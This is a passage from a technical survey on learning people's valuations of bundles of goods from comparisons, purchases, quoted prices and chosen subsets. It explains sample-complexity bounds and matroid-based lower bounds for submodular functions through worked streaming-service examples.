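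It is not known whether this gap is necessary. The lower bounds from Balcan and colleagues limit the separation factor, not the dependence on ε. Part of the gap comes from a loose step in the proof. After step 5, no landmark can be the lower end of two remaining pairs, since one pair would lie inside the other. At most m − 1 pairs therefore remain, and only their errors can affect predictions, so an error rate of ε/m for each separator is enough. The learner must still be confident about every pair it tries, but that adds only a logarithmic term. The bound then falls to about n/ε², or roughly 750,000 bundles in the example. Balcan and colleagues obtain the same dependence on ε for some special classes that need no separation, where the learner can fit separators for neighbouring landmarks only.

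The other factor of 1/ε arises because, with submodular functions, the learner cannot tell which pairs are well separated. If the customer marked every pair that differed by more than a factor of √n, the learner could drop the others and find one set of weights that ordered all the marked pairs correctly, and about n/ε random pairs would be enough. Additive functions can be learned from comparisons without this factor, since their comparison rules have a low VC dimension and ordinary PAC learning needs only about n/ε random pairs.

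*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies a related problem in AI alignment, in which the learner sees whether each training response is good or bad. The paper treats the choice between two responses as a partial comparison, which has no right answer when both are good or both are bad. The learner can identify these ties and train only on the remaining pairs. A customer who says only that AC is better than AB doesn't reveal whether either set is good on its own.

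A learner that can choose its own bundles, instead of relying on random ones, can do much better when values have only a few levels. Suppose a customer's satisfaction with a bundle is always a whole number from 0 to 4, never falls as items are added, and has diminishing returns. Every bundle then contains some set of at most four items that is worth as much as the whole bundle. To find this set, add the bundle's items one at a time and keep only those that raise the value. Each kept item raises it by at least 1, so at most four are kept. The learner can therefore sort all bundles of up to four items and judge any larger bundle by the best small one inside it.

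With 100 items, there are about 4.1 million bundles of at most four items. If the learner only has to rank bundles whose values differ by more than a factor of 2, the 5,050 bundles of one or two items are enough, because splitting four items into two pairs always leaves one pair with at least half the value. Balcan and colleagues prove a general version of this result that covers every pair of bundles whose values are far enough apart, not just most pairs from some distribution.

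### Separation by a fixed amount

When most values are close together, a difference is more useful than a ratio. For functions with values between 0 and 1, Balcan and colleagues give a second algorithm that aims to rank correctly most pairs of sets whose values differ by at least a fixed amount β. In the example with 100 equally valuable items, each worth 0.01 on this scale, about 18% of random pairs differ by at least 0.1, but almost none differ by a factor of 10.

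This version works only under the uniform distribution, where every bundle is equally likely. Under that distribution, a polynomial whose terms each involve at most k items can approximate any monotone submodular function with values between 0 and 1. The learner can give a weight to every group of up to k items and then use linear separators as before.

The approximation is good on average but can be poor for particular bundles, so a few training bundles may fall on the wrong side of the best separator even when two landmarks differ by more than β. The algorithm therefore keeps a pair of landmarks if the training error rate is low enough. It must also find the separator with the fewest errors, the same NP-hard problem that arises with noisy values. Balcan and colleagues call the algorithm efficient only if a solver for that problem is available.

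For fixed β and ε, the number of examples is polynomial in n, but the exponent is very large. If β and ε are both 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the formula gives groups of up to about 190,000 items. With 100 items, the learner would need a separate weight for every possible bundle, so the theorem gives no practical help at that size. Balcan and colleagues list finding a better bound as an open problem, even for learners who see the values themselves.

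### Asking how much better

A graded comparison records which option is better and by how much. Exact grades would let comparisons provide the same information as values. If the customer reports the exact difference in value between two bundles, comparing a bundle with the empty bundle reveals that bundle's value, and Balcan and Harvey's bound of about n/ε examples applies. People's grades are rarely that precise, so the practical question is how much rough grades help.

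In *Deep Submodular Peripteral Networks*, Bhatt, Das and Bilmes (2024) train a neural network on graded comparisons between sets. The network first turns each item into a list of non-negative features. It then combines each feature across the items in the set, for example by taking the sum or the maximum, and passes the results through layers of increasing concave functions with non-negative weights. This design guarantees that the learned function is monotone and submodular, whatever the training data.

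The training loss is |Δ|·log(1 + exp(1 − d/Δ)), where Δ is the reported difference between two sets and d is the network's difference. For the viewer, A is worth 3 more than B, while AC is worth only 1 more than AB. If the network gives both differences as 1, the loss is about 0.69 for AC and AB but 3.24 for A and B, so training concentrates on the larger mistake. However, the loss keeps falling even after the network's difference exceeds the reported one. A network that already orders every pair correctly could reduce its loss further by multiplying all its values by 10, so a low loss doesn't guarantee correct values.

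Bhatt and colleagues tested the method on a function that measures how well a small set of images represents a large collection. They computed the grades from this function, so the experiment involved no human answers. On a dataset with 100 classes of images, they used the learned function to choose 100 images from outside the training data. The chosen set scored 92% as high as a set chosen using the true function, compared with 90% when the network learned from ungraded comparisons. A simple classifier trained on the chosen images was 67.8% accurate when the network learned from graded comparisons and 62.8% accurate when it learned from ungraded ones.

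The choice of sets to compare mattered more than the grades. During training, Bhatt and colleagues added comparisons involving sets that the network or the true function rated especially high or low. Without those comparisons, the score fell to 83% and the classifier's accuracy to 47.7%. Bhatt and colleagues give no bound on the number of comparisons the network needs or on its accuracy, so these experiments are the main evidence for the method.

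Later work on reward models provides some theory for graded comparisons. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat each grade as an estimate of the share of people who prefer the first response. "Slightly better", for example, could mean that 75% of people prefer it. Their main assumption is that the grades for each pair average out to the true share. They prove that finer grades reduce the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of functions can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on the error from a limited sample.

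For example, suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. If annotators can only answer 1 for "better" or 0 for "worse", their answers average 0.8 with a variance of 0.16. If they can also answer 0.5 for "the same", and 60% answer "better" and 40% answer "the same", the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06. But Liu and colleagues show that with unlimited data, both kinds of label lead to the same training objective. Their grades also measure agreement rather than importance, since everyone may prefer a response that is only trivially better.

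In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe two language models, one of which avoids a serious medical error on one prompt while the other gives slightly better answers on two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but two people who agree on all three could still disagree about which model is better overall because they weigh the prompts differently. Whitfill and Slocum use this to prove that no algorithm can always find the preferred model from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, even when those comparisons are noise-free. Comparing whole models directly would identify the preferred one, but they estimate that a single such comparison might take a person weeks.

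They instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected judgments on more than 25,000 pairs of responses. They prove that training on these amounts finds the best available model if the amounts are exact and cover every prompt and response. This result assumes unlimited data and gives no sample complexity.

In one experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so people could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on ordinary comparisons. Annotators said that giving an amount took about 6–10% longer than giving an ordinary comparison. But the payments were hypothetical, so people may have misstated what they would pay.

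## Learning from the option someone chooses

Shops record what customers buy but seldom ask them to compare two bundles of goods. Each purchase still implies many comparisons, because the customer preferred that bundle to every other one they could afford. Economists call inference from such records revealed-preference analysis. In the learning-theory version, each example consists of a price list, a budget and the bundle someone bought. The buyer always picks the affordable bundle that an unknown utility function ranks highest. Price lists and budgets come from a fixed distribution, and the learner has to predict what the same buyer will choose at new prices.

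### Why concave utility is too weak an assumption

Much of economics assumes only that utility is monotone, so that more is never worse, and concave, so that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the average of the two. By Afriat's theorem (1967), if any monotone utility function explains a finite list of purchases, then a monotone, concave, piecewise linear one does too. So no finite list of purchases can rule out concavity, just as no ordering in which more is strictly better can rule out submodularity.

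Suppose streaming services A and B each cost $1 a day. A viewer spends a budget of $5.01 entirely on A, $5.02 entirely on B, $5.03 entirely on A, and so on. These choices never conflict, because whatever the viewer bought with a larger budget was unaffordable with a smaller one. Some monotone, concave utility function therefore explains them, and the same is true of any other pattern of As and Bs. An analyst who has seen the choices at a thousand budgets between $5 and $6 still can't predict whether the viewer would buy A or B at a budget in between.

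According to *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012), Beigman and Vohra proved in 2006 that the class of all monotone utility functions has infinite fat-shattering dimension, a counterpart of VC dimension for rules that output numbers. No finite number of purchases is therefore enough for an algorithm to guarantee useful predictions for every distribution. Beigman and Vohra also found that learning becomes possible under a condition that limits how far purchases can jump.

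Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, use a similar condition, assuming that purchases change by at most L times the change in prices and income. The viewer above switches from 5.01 days of A to 5.02 days of B when the budget rises by one cent, so the condition rules this behaviour out for any L below about 700. Under this condition, any rule that fits enough randomly sampled purchases is, on average, close to the buyer's true behaviour.

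Gauthier and colleagues use this to interpret tests of rationality. A consumer whose ten grocery trips contain no contradictions may be rational, or ten trips may be too few to expose any. Their theorems give a number of purchases sufficient to detect a departure from rationality of a given size. The calculation requires knowing L, which they acknowledge may be hard to determine in practice.

### Buying in order of value per dollar

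Zadimoghaddam and Roth make the much stronger assumption that utility is additive. Goods are divisible, and the buyer can take up to one unit of each. The buyer therefore buys goods in order of value per dollar until the money runs out, so they buy a partial unit of at most one good.

A second viewer has a budget of $90 and can subscribe to a service for part of a year. This viewer's values for a year of each service really are additive.

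| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a full year | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Price of a full year | $80 | $50 | $20 |
| Value per $100 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Share of the year bought | 1/4 | all | all |

This viewer buys C, then B, and spends the last $20 on three months of A, for a total value of 6. Starting with A, the most valuable service, would leave $10 for half a year of C and give a total of 5.

An analyst who sees this purchase but doesn't know the values can infer limits on their ratios. The viewer bought all of B and only part of A, so B offers at least as much value per dollar as A. This means B is worth at least 50/80, or 5/8, as much as A. If the price of B rises to $70, the viewer buys C and spends the remaining $70 on A, which shows that B is worth at most 7/8 as much as A. The true ratio is 3/4. The analyst can now predict which of the two the viewer will buy first whenever B's price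 is less than 5/8 or more than 7/8 of A's.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound of this kind for every pair of goods and tightens them with each purchase. To predict a new purchase, it picks any values that satisfy all the bounds. There are about d² pairs for d goods, and the proof requires each pair to cause an error on at most about an ε/d² fraction of new purchases. The number of purchases needed therefore grows like d²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

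### Purchases as classification with many labels

The d² ratios are not independent, since d values determine all of them. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, use this by treating each purchase as a classification problem in which the price list and budget are the input and the chosen bundle is the label. The label is always the bundle with the highest weighted sum of features, where the features are the quantities of the goods and the weights are their unknown values.

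When the buyer can't afford everything, the chosen bundle uses the whole budget and includes a fraction of at most one good. With the prices in the table, five bundles meet these conditions. The algorithm looks for the weight vector with the smallest norm under which every purchased bundle scores at least 1 higher than each of the other candidates. This is a multiclass support vector machine, a standard method in machine learning.

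The number of rival bundles can grow exponentially with d, but the algorithm only has to check the runner-up. Balcan and colleagues show that the runner-up can always be reached from the best bundle by moving money from one good to another, so finding it takes time proportional to d. In the example, moving the $50 spent on B to A gives the runner-up, which consists of C and seven-eighths of A and is worth 5.5.

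The number of purchases needed is at most a constant times (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. Every algorithm needs at least a constant times (d − 1 + log(1/δ))/ε, so the upper bound is tight apart from the factor log(1/ε). For 100 goods, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the upper bound is about 2,300 purchases and the lower bound about 1,000, ignoring constants. With ε = 1%, the upper bound rises to about 46,000. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's earlier bound, which uses a single parameter for error and confidence, gives about 1.15 million purchases for 100 goods when that parameter is 10%.

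These figures are for predicting purchases exactly. A predicted bundle counts as an error even if it is worth only slightly less to the buyer than the real one, so there is no approximation factor like the √n for labelled values. The learned values are meaningful only relative to one another, because doubling all of them would not change any purchase.

A buyer may sometimes act against their own preferences. If an additive function explains all but a fraction η of purchases, a learner can still get within ε of that error rate. The bound on the number of purchases needed then grows like d·log(d/ε)/ε², and is about 69,000 in the example with ε = 10%.

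### Beyond additive utility

The classification argument works whenever utility is a weighted sum of known features, and the number of features takes the place of d. For example, the original viewer, who counts different shows, values A at 6, B at 3 and C at 2, with 2 subtracted for having both A and B. A feature for each service and each pair of services is enough to describe this viewer exactly. With 100 services, there would be 5,050 features and the bound would be about 116,000 purchases. The sample bound also holds for goods that buyers can't divide, although there may be no efficient algorithm.

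Balcan and colleagues also allow each good to lose value as the buyer gets more of it. If the value of each good falls in up to k steps at known quantities, the number of purchases needed grows like k·d/ε.

Perfect complements are the easiest case. Suppose a baker uses flour, butter and sugar in fixed proportions and has no use for any surplus. If the budget is too small to buy everything the baker could use, one purchase reveals the proportions, which are enough to predict every later purchase. Choices usually carry less information than values, but here they carry more, because the value of a set of ingredients depends only on whichever ingredient runs out first. The bound for learning from values grows like d/ε, while the bound for learning from purchases doesn't grow with d.

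A seller who can set prices to learn about a buyer can find additive values exactly. The seller gives the buyer just enough money for a little of one good, prices all but two goods very high, and adjusts the price of one of those two until the buyer switches. Repeating this for each good takes a number of purchases proportional to the number of goods, d, times the number of binary digits needed to write down a value.

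### Learning from quoted prices

In the quoted-price set-up from *Learning Valuation Functions*, each example shows only whether a customer buys a random bundle at the seller's price. Balcan and colleagues show that a learner can achieve almost the same approximation factor from these decisions as from stated values.

Their algorithm modifies the method that turns labelled bundles into points for a linear separator. If the customer buys bundle S at price q, then f(S) is at least q, so the algorithm appends q² to the list of items and labels the point positive. If the customer refuses, f(S) is less than q, so it appends n·q² and labels the point negative. AC is worth 8 to the original viewer, so a purchase at a price of 5 gives the positive point (1, 0, 1, 25), and a refusal at 10 gives the negative point (1, 0, 1, 300). The weights of 60, 20 and 8 used earlier for stated values give AC a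 total of 68, which is above 25 and below 300, so they classify both points correctly. They also classify every other bundle correctly at every price.

A price far from the bundle's value is uninformative, since a customer who buys AC for 1 could value it at almost anything. The seller doesn't know the value in advance, so the algorithm picks prices at random from a list in which each is a fixed percentage higher than the last. If values are whole dollars up to $1,000, 46 prices, each one-sixth higher than the last, cover the range. When the learned function is badly wrong about a bundle, the separator is certain to misclassify that bundle only if the price is next to its true value, which may happen only once in 46 draws. The separator's error rate must therefore be ε/46 rather than ε, which takes roughly 46 times as many examples.

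In general, the approximation factor for monotone submodular functions is (1 + η)√n, where the analyst chooses η between 0 and 1. The number of examples grows like n·log(H)/(ηε), where H is the highest possible value. The list of 46 prices corresponds to η = 0.5 and gives a factor of 15 for 100 items. Lowering η to 0.1 reduces the factor to 11 but requires 212 prices.

Few shops would set all their prices at random, but Balcan and colleagues show that a seller can charge the usual price most of the time and a random one only occasionally, though the seller then needs more examples. Customers who notice the random prices might refuse a fair price in the hope of a lower one later. Chambers and colleagues point out that strategic behaviour can distort what an analyst infers from choices, but their results, like the others here, assume that people choose sincerely.

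### Choices over time and under uncertainty

Decision theorists often study choices between two options whose payoffs arrive at different times or depend on chance. Suppose a plan pays known amounts over T periods, and a person values it by a weighted sum of the payments. Basu and Echenique studied the same kind of sum for choices under uncertainty and proved that the resulting class of preferences has a VC dimension between T − 1 and T + 1. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) shows that the same bounds hold when the weights must fall over time.

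The VC dimension is far lower if the weights follow a known formula. Under exponential discounting, for example, a payment loses the same percentage of its value with each period of delay, so a single number δ (unrelated to the confidence level) determines all the weights. After dividing out a common factor, the difference in value between two plans is a polynomial in δ of degree at most T − 1. The person's preference can change only where this polynomial is zero, which happens for at most T − 1 values of δ.

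With m pairs of plans there are at most m(T − 1) such points, so as δ varies, the answers can form only about m(T − 1) different patterns. Labelling the pairs in every possible way would require 2^m patterns, so the VC dimension grows only like log T. For daily payments over a year, it is between 8 and about 12, compared with at least 364 for unrestricted weights. With ε = 1% and 95% confidence, learning requires about 1,500 choices instead of about 37,000, ignoring constants.

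Chase and Prasad prove similar results for two models in which people are especially impatient about short delays. But the analyst must know the right formula. If someone is unusually impatient today but patient about next year, exponential discounting won't fit their choices, no matter how many the analyst observes.

A low VC dimension ensures good predictions, but it isn't enough to recover the parameters themselves. Chambers and colleagues study options that pay out a different lottery over money in each state of the world, such as rain or sunshine. They prove that if the estimated preferences converge to the true ones, the estimated attitude to risk also converges to the true one. For many standard models, so does the estimated way of weighing the states, including the person's beliefs.

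Their theorem assumes that more money is better. It sets the utility of the lowest possible amount to 0 and that of the highest to 1, which rules out estimates like the earlier 1 + f/k. They also show that a suitable sequence of two-option questions makes the estimated preferences converge in the first place.

When choices are noisy, Chambers and colleagues pick the utility function that matches the most answers. People may make mistakes more often on some pairs than on others, as long as their chance of choosing the better option always exceeds one half by some minimum amount. For options described by three quantities, the earlier figure of 64 times as many choices to halve the error bound assumes that a small change in an option can change its utility only slightly. If the analyst instead assumes that doubling both options never changes which is better, the figure is 4,096.

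These results rely on options that can vary continuously. Choices among the viewer's seven bundles can never distinguish the true values from their cubes, but choices between gambles, like the reseller's coin flip, can. If people judge gambles by their average value, enough of these choices determine the values up to a shift and a change of scale.

### When only the best subset is visible

Some records of choices contain neither prices nor a budget. For example, parents-to-be select products for a gift registry, or a chemist picks promising compounds from a database. Each record shows the available items and the subset someone chose, which the analyst assumes to be the best. A record of which of N chatbot responses a person liked most has the same form, with single responses in place of subsets.

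Suppose the original viewer considers each service to cost as much as 1.5 shows are worth. The viewer then chooses AC, but so would someone with either of the other value functions in this table:

| Bundle | Shows minus cost | Additive (4.5, −0.5, 0.5) | Only AC has value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AB | 4 | 4 | 0 |
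| AC | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| BC | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ABC | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The middle two columns agree on every bundle that contains A. But if A closes down, the viewer will take both B and C, while the additive function predicts C alone. Someone who values only AC would be indifferent among all the remaining bundles. More records of the same menu would not distinguish these functions, but a single record of a menu without A would.

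Ou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neural Set Functions Under the Optimal Subset Oracle*, train neural networks on data of this kind. They assume that the probability of choosing a subset is proportional to the exponential of its value, and they look for the value function that makes the observed choices likely. Under the true values in the table, the probability of AC is about 37%. Doubling all the values raises it to 53%, and larger multiples bring it closer to 100%. If the viewer always picks AC, scaling up these values therefore always makes the observed choices more likely, so the scale of the learned function has no meaning. Özcan, Shi and Ioannidis (2024), in *Learning Set Functions with Implicit Differentiation*, note that multiplying the values by a positive constant does not change the best subset but does change how random the model's choices are.

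Calculating these probabilities exactly means adding up a term for every subset, which is over a billion terms for 30 items. Ou and colleagues instead give each item its own probability of being chosen, and repeatedly update it to the logistic function of the average value that the item adds to random subsets of the others. For the viewer, every service starts at 50%, and the first update gives 97% for A and 62% for both B and C. The second update lowers B to 39%, because B is less useful when A is likely to be chosen. The two most likely services are then A and C, which is correct. Training adjusts the neural network so that the final probabilities match the subsets people chose.

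Ou and colleagues tested the method on Amazon baby registries, with 30 products in each menu. They scored each prediction by the number of products in both the predicted and the actual subset, divided by the number in either. The best version of their method averaged 0.83 for diaper products and 0.68 for toys, compared with 0.58 and 0.44 for an earlier method that builds subsets one item at a time. For furniture and car seats, it scored about 0.2, no better than the earlier method.

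The experiment is a weaker test of learning preferences than it may seem. The registries show only what customers selected, so Ou and colleagues filled each menu with random products from the same category. Customers may never have seen those products, so they did not necessarily reject them. A high score could partly reflect an ability to distinguish products that belong together from a random assortment.

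The repeated updates can also diverge, as Özcan and colleagues often observed. They prove that the updates converge to a unique answer if every value is smaller in magnitude than 1 divided by the number of items. The analyst can ensure this by shrinking all the values, but with 30 items, every value must then lie between −1/30 and 1/30. Under the model, no subset is then more than about 7% more likely than any other, and each item's probability stays between 48% and 52%. The order of the items may still be useful, but the probabilities no longer describe someone who reliably picks the best subset.

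*Advancing Optimal Subset Oracle via Learning Relaxation of Neural Set Functions* (Shi, Ou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random subsets in each update with a smooth function that the network learns directly. This raised the score of Ou and colleagues' method from 0.17 to 0.36 for furniture, from 0.83 to 0.90 for diaper products, and from 0.59 to 0.99 on an artificial task of separating two interlocking crescents of points.

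Shi and colleagues also prove that, under a weakened form of diminishing returns, one version of their procedure finds a solution worth at least a fixed fraction of the learned function's maximum. The guaranteed fraction is at most 1/e, or about 37%. The guarantee covers only how well the procedure maximizes the learned function, which may be far from the person's true values. Their network also does not enforce the form of diminishing returns that the proof requires.

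None of these papers bounds the number of choices needed to learn a good value function. Ou and colleagues also acknowledge that their training objective does not bound the likelihood they want to maximize. The 2014 result on purchases gives sample bounds for simpler models, in which the value function is a weighted sum of fixed features. Ou and colleagues describe each product by 768 numbers. If a subset's value were a weighted sum of its products' numbers, about 17,700 registries would be enough to predict the exact subset 90% of the time, ignoring constants. But such a function adds each product's value separately, so it could not represent two products that do the same job. The neural networks can represent this because they learn their own features, but the theorem does not cover learned features.

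## How much the assumption of diminishing returns helps

More data does not improve the √(n + 1) factor of Balcan and Harvey's algorithm. A better algorithm might, but Balcan and Harvey also prove that no learner can guarantee a factor much better than the cube root of n from polynomially many examples if it assumes only diminishing returns and must handle every distribution of bundles. Their proof constructs value functions so irregular that the bundles a learner has seen do not help it predict the values of the others.

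### Bundles that can be high or low at will

The proof needs a long list of bundles such that, for every way of marking the bundles high or low, some submodular function gives a large value to every high bundle and a small value to every low one.

Balcan and Harvey find such functions among the rank functions of matroids. A matroid is a rule that classes some sets of items as free of redundancy, in a way that generalizes the linear independence of vectors. The rank of a set is the size of its largest subset without redundancy. For example, suppose each of 100 streaming services carries one of ten shows. A set of services is free of redundancy if no two carry the same show, and the rank of any set is the number of different shows it carries. Rank functions always have diminishing returns, and no item adds more than 1 to the rank.

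Caps are a simple way to lower the value of a chosen bundle. Suppose every item is worth 1, but a viewer can use only two items from a bundle of ten. That bundle is then worth 2 instead of 10. If the bundles on the list have no items in common, capping any selection of them still gives a matroid rank function. But n items can form at most n disjoint bundles, so a learner with polynomially many examples could see them all.

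A longer list needs overlapping bundles, and separate caps on overlapping bundles can break diminishing returns. In an example from Balcan and Harvey, a viewer can use at most two of items 1, 2 and 3, and at most two of items 3, 4 and 5. Adding item 5 to the bundle {2, 3, 4} leaves its value at 3, but adding it to the larger bundle {1, 2, 3, 4} raises the value from 3 to 4, because the viewer can then use 1, 2, 4 and 5. A third cap restores diminishing returns by limiting the viewer to three of the five items, which is the sum of the two caps minus the overlap (2 + 2 − 1).

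A long list needs a joint cap of this kind for every small group of low bundles. If the bundles overlapped heavily, these caps would be tight enough to lower the value of the high bundles too. Any small group of bundles in the list must therefore contain almost as many different items as it would with no overlap. Computer scientists call a network with this property an expander, and bundles chosen at random usually form one. Balcan and Harvey drop the joint caps on larger groups and instead limit the value of every bundle to n^(1/3). Otherwise, a list of more than n low bundles would have a negative joint cap.

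The result is a list of k bundles of n^(1/3) items each, where k can grow faster than any fixed power of n. For every way of marking the bundles high or low, some matroid rank function gives each high bundle the value n^(1/3) and each low bundle the value 8·log₂k.

Suppose a learner uses at most n^c examples, for some constant c, drawn uniformly at random from a list of 8n^c bundles, each marked high or low by a coin flip. The examples cover at most an eighth of the list. Each remaining bundle is still equally likely to be high or low, so any prediction for it is badly wrong with probability at least 1/2. On average, the learner fails on at least 7/16 of the distribution, so for some function in the family, it has at least a 1 in 8 chance of failing on a quarter of the distribution or more.

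Switching to additive error does not help. If the values are rescaled so that high bundles are worth 1, the values of low bundles approach 0 as n grows, and the learner can do no better than guess ½ for each unseen bundle. Feldman and Vondrák (2015) conclude in *Optimal Bounds on Approximation of Submodular and XOS Functions by Juntas* that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a non-trivial average error for general distributions.

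### What does not help the learner

The lower bound still holds if the learner knows the distribution and can use earlier answers to choose which bundle to evaluate next. Each answer is a whole number no larger than n^(1/3), so it carries fewer than log₂n bits. The marks on the list contain k bits. If k is much larger than the total number of bits in the answers, most of the marks remain almost completely uncertain.

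Making the stronger assumption that valuations have the gross substitutes property does not help either. A valuation has this property if raising the prices of some items never reduces the buyer's demand for items whose prices stay the same. Economists like it because it lets simple auctions with a price for each item find an efficient allocation. All matroid rank functions have the property, so the lower bound applies to gross substitutes too, as Balcan and colleagues note in *Learning Valuation Functions*. The construction also settled whether a bidder can always describe such a valuation briefly, a question several economists had raised. Balcan and Harvey show that some of these valuations have no description of polynomial length, even one accurate only to within a factor of about n^(1/3)/log n.

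Balcan and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons. A learner that has seen neither of two bundles can only guess which is better. So for some function in the family, the learner has at least a 4% chance of misranking at least 4% of random pairs, counting only pairs whose values differ by a factor of about n^(1/3)/log n.

For XOS functions, the earlier construction with unknown favourites raises the lower bound to about √n/log n, close to what the algorithms achieve. For submodular functions, the lower bound is only about the cube root of n, while the algorithms achieve about the square root. Balcan and Harvey suspect that the square root is correct, but Balcan and colleagues still listed the question as open in 2016. Assuming diminishing returns instead of the weaker XOS property could therefore reduce the worst-case factor for a million items from about 1,000 to about 100 at best,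 and may not reduce it at all.

### How many items the lower bound needs

The cube root of n describes what happens as n grows without limit. For a specific n, the bound has force only if the high value n^(1/3) exceeds the low value 8t, where t = log₂k = c·log₂(n) + 3. The following table assumes that the learner has n examples, so c = 1:

| Items | High value | Low value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
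| 1 million | 100 | 183 | no gap |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 263 | 3.8 |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 343 | 29 |

With a million items, the supposedly low value is larger than the high one, so the construction proves nothing. The high value overtakes the low one at about nine million items. If the learner has n² examples, the ratio for a billion items falls to 2. With fewer examples, a gap appears at a smaller number of items, but the theorem requires a list of at least eight bundles, which makes the low value at least 24. The construction therefore never produces a gap with fewer than 13,824 items.

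These figures apply only to this construction. Another family of submodular functions might be hard for every learner to approximate even with far fewer items. With 100 items, the best general guarantee is a factor of about 10, but this lower bound does not rule out a factor close to 1.

The XOS construction gives a meaningful bound with far fewer items. For a million items, its proof gives a list of about 60,000 bundles, each containing at least 500 items, and no two bundles share more than 13 items. A learner with 7,500 examples sees at most an eighth of that list and cannot guarantee an approximation factor better than about 38.

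### Functions that are nearly additive

The hard functions are extreme in that an item can be worth 1 on its own and nothing once the buyer has enough others. Curvature measures how much of its value an item can lose this way. Each item has a ratio, the value it adds to all the other items divided by its value alone, and the curvature κ is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios. In the original streaming example, A has 6 shows and adds 4 to B and C, B has 3 and adds 1, and C has 2 and adds 2. The smallest ratio is B's 1/3, so κ is 2/3.

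An item never adds less than 1 − κ times its value alone. A bundle is therefore worth at least 1 − κ times the sum of its items' separate values, and at most that sum. If κ is 0.5, adding up the separate values is accurate to within a factor of 2 on every bundle, however many items there are. This requires only the values of the n single items and no random examples. For the viewer, the guaranteed factor is 3, but the largest actual error is for A and B, whose separate values sum to 9 although the pair is worth 7.

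Iyer and colleagues combine this idea with Balcan and Harvey's algorithm. They subtract 1 − κ times the sum of separate values from every training value, which leaves a function that is still monotone and submodular. They learn that function from the examples and then add the subtracted part back. The approximation error affects only the learned part, so the overall factor is

√(n + 1) / (1 + (√(n + 1) − 1)(1 − κ)).

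For 100 items, this factor is about 1.8 when κ is 0.5 and 5.3 when κ is 0.9, compared with 2 and 10 for simple addition. When κ is 1, this factor equals the original one, about 10.

For large n and κ below 1, the formula approaches 1/(1 − κ), which is the best possible factor. Iyer and colleagues show this by mixing the hard matroid functions with an additive one, with weights κ and 1 − κ. High bundles are still worth n^(1/3), but low ones are now worth at least 1 − κ times that. With a billion items, n examples and κ = 0.5, the ratio of high to low values falls from 3.8 to 1.6. Balcan and colleagues prove matching results for comparisons, where the learner achieves a separation of √n or 1/(1 − κ), whichever is smaller.

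An analyst can calculate κ from 2n + 1 values, or 201 for 100 items: the value of each item alone, of the full set, and of the full set without each item. Random data will rarely include these bundles, and people may find it hard to value 99 items at once. A single redundant item also ruins the guarantee. If a fourth service carried the same two shows as C, dropping either service from the full set would not lower its value, and κ would be 1.

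Iyer and colleagues therefore also define a curvature for each bundle that averages over its items instead of using the worst one. In the bundle of A, B and C, the numbers of shows that each item adds to the other two sum to 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. The items' separate values sum to 11, so the average curvature is 1 − 7/11, or about 0.36. This guarantees that the sum of the separate values is at most 1.32 times the bundle's value. The actual ratio is 11/9, or about 1.22.

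Sometimes the form of the function limits the error even if its curvature hasn't been measured. Suppose a bundle's value is a sum of terms, each the square root of a total of non-negative item weights. Adding up the items' separate values then overstates the value of a 16-item bundle by at most a factor of 4, compared with up to 16 for submodular functions in general.

### Functions built from few parts

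Any function that is zero on the empty set can be written as a coverage calculation, in which each group of items has a weight and a bundle's value is the total weight of the groups that share at least one item with it. For the viewer, the weights are the numbers of shows carried by A alone (4), B alone (1), C alone (2) and both A and B (2). The bundle of A and C shares an item with the groups weighted 4, 2 and 2, which gives the correct value of 8. Each function has exactly one set of weights, but in general that set includes a weight for every possible group, and some weights may be negative.

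If only groups of up to k items have non-zero weights, there are far fewer weights to learn. With 100 items and k = 2, there are 5,050, and each labelled bundle gives one linear equation in them. If the earlier equations don't already determine a new bundle's value, labelling that bundle adds an independent equation, which can happen at most 5,050 times. So after about 50,500 random bundles, the learner can calculate the exact value of a new bundle at least 90% of the time on average. This figure has no hidden constants. With k = 3, it rises to about 1.7 million bundles.

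This class can be learned from comparisons too, because the difference in value between two bundles is also a weighted sum. Balcan and colleagues prove that their landmark algorithm needs no separation between values for this class, with a bound that grows like n^k/ε². Fitting one set of weights directly to random pairs takes about n^k/ε of them.

None of this requires diminishing returns. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a stamp collector who values a complete series more than the total value of its stamps taken separately. If no series has more than k stamps, the collector's function belongs to this class, even though the stamps are complements. The same is true of skis and ski boots. Knowing a limit on how many items interact therefore helps much more than knowing only that returns diminish.

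Coverage functions, by contrast, allow groups of any size but no negative weights. Earlier results showed that they can be learned from labelled values to any desired accuracy, given unlimited computing time. For comparisons, Balcan and colleagues achieve a separation of 1 + ε with a number of examples that grows as n³/ε⁵, which is 100 billion for 100 items and ε = 10%. The learner again needs a solver for an NP-hard problem.

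Many submodular functions are not coverage functions. For example, if three services each carry one different show and a viewer has time for only two shows, each service is worth 1, each pair is worth 2, and all three together are still worth 2. Returns diminish, but the weight of the group of three would have to be −1. Seven values are enough to detect this, by adding the values of the three single items, subtracting the values of the three pairs, and adding the value of all three. For a coverage function, the result is the weight that all three items share, so it can't be negative. It is 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 for the viewer with limited time and 11 − 20 + 9 = 0 for the original viewer. If at most two items ever interact, the result must be zero.

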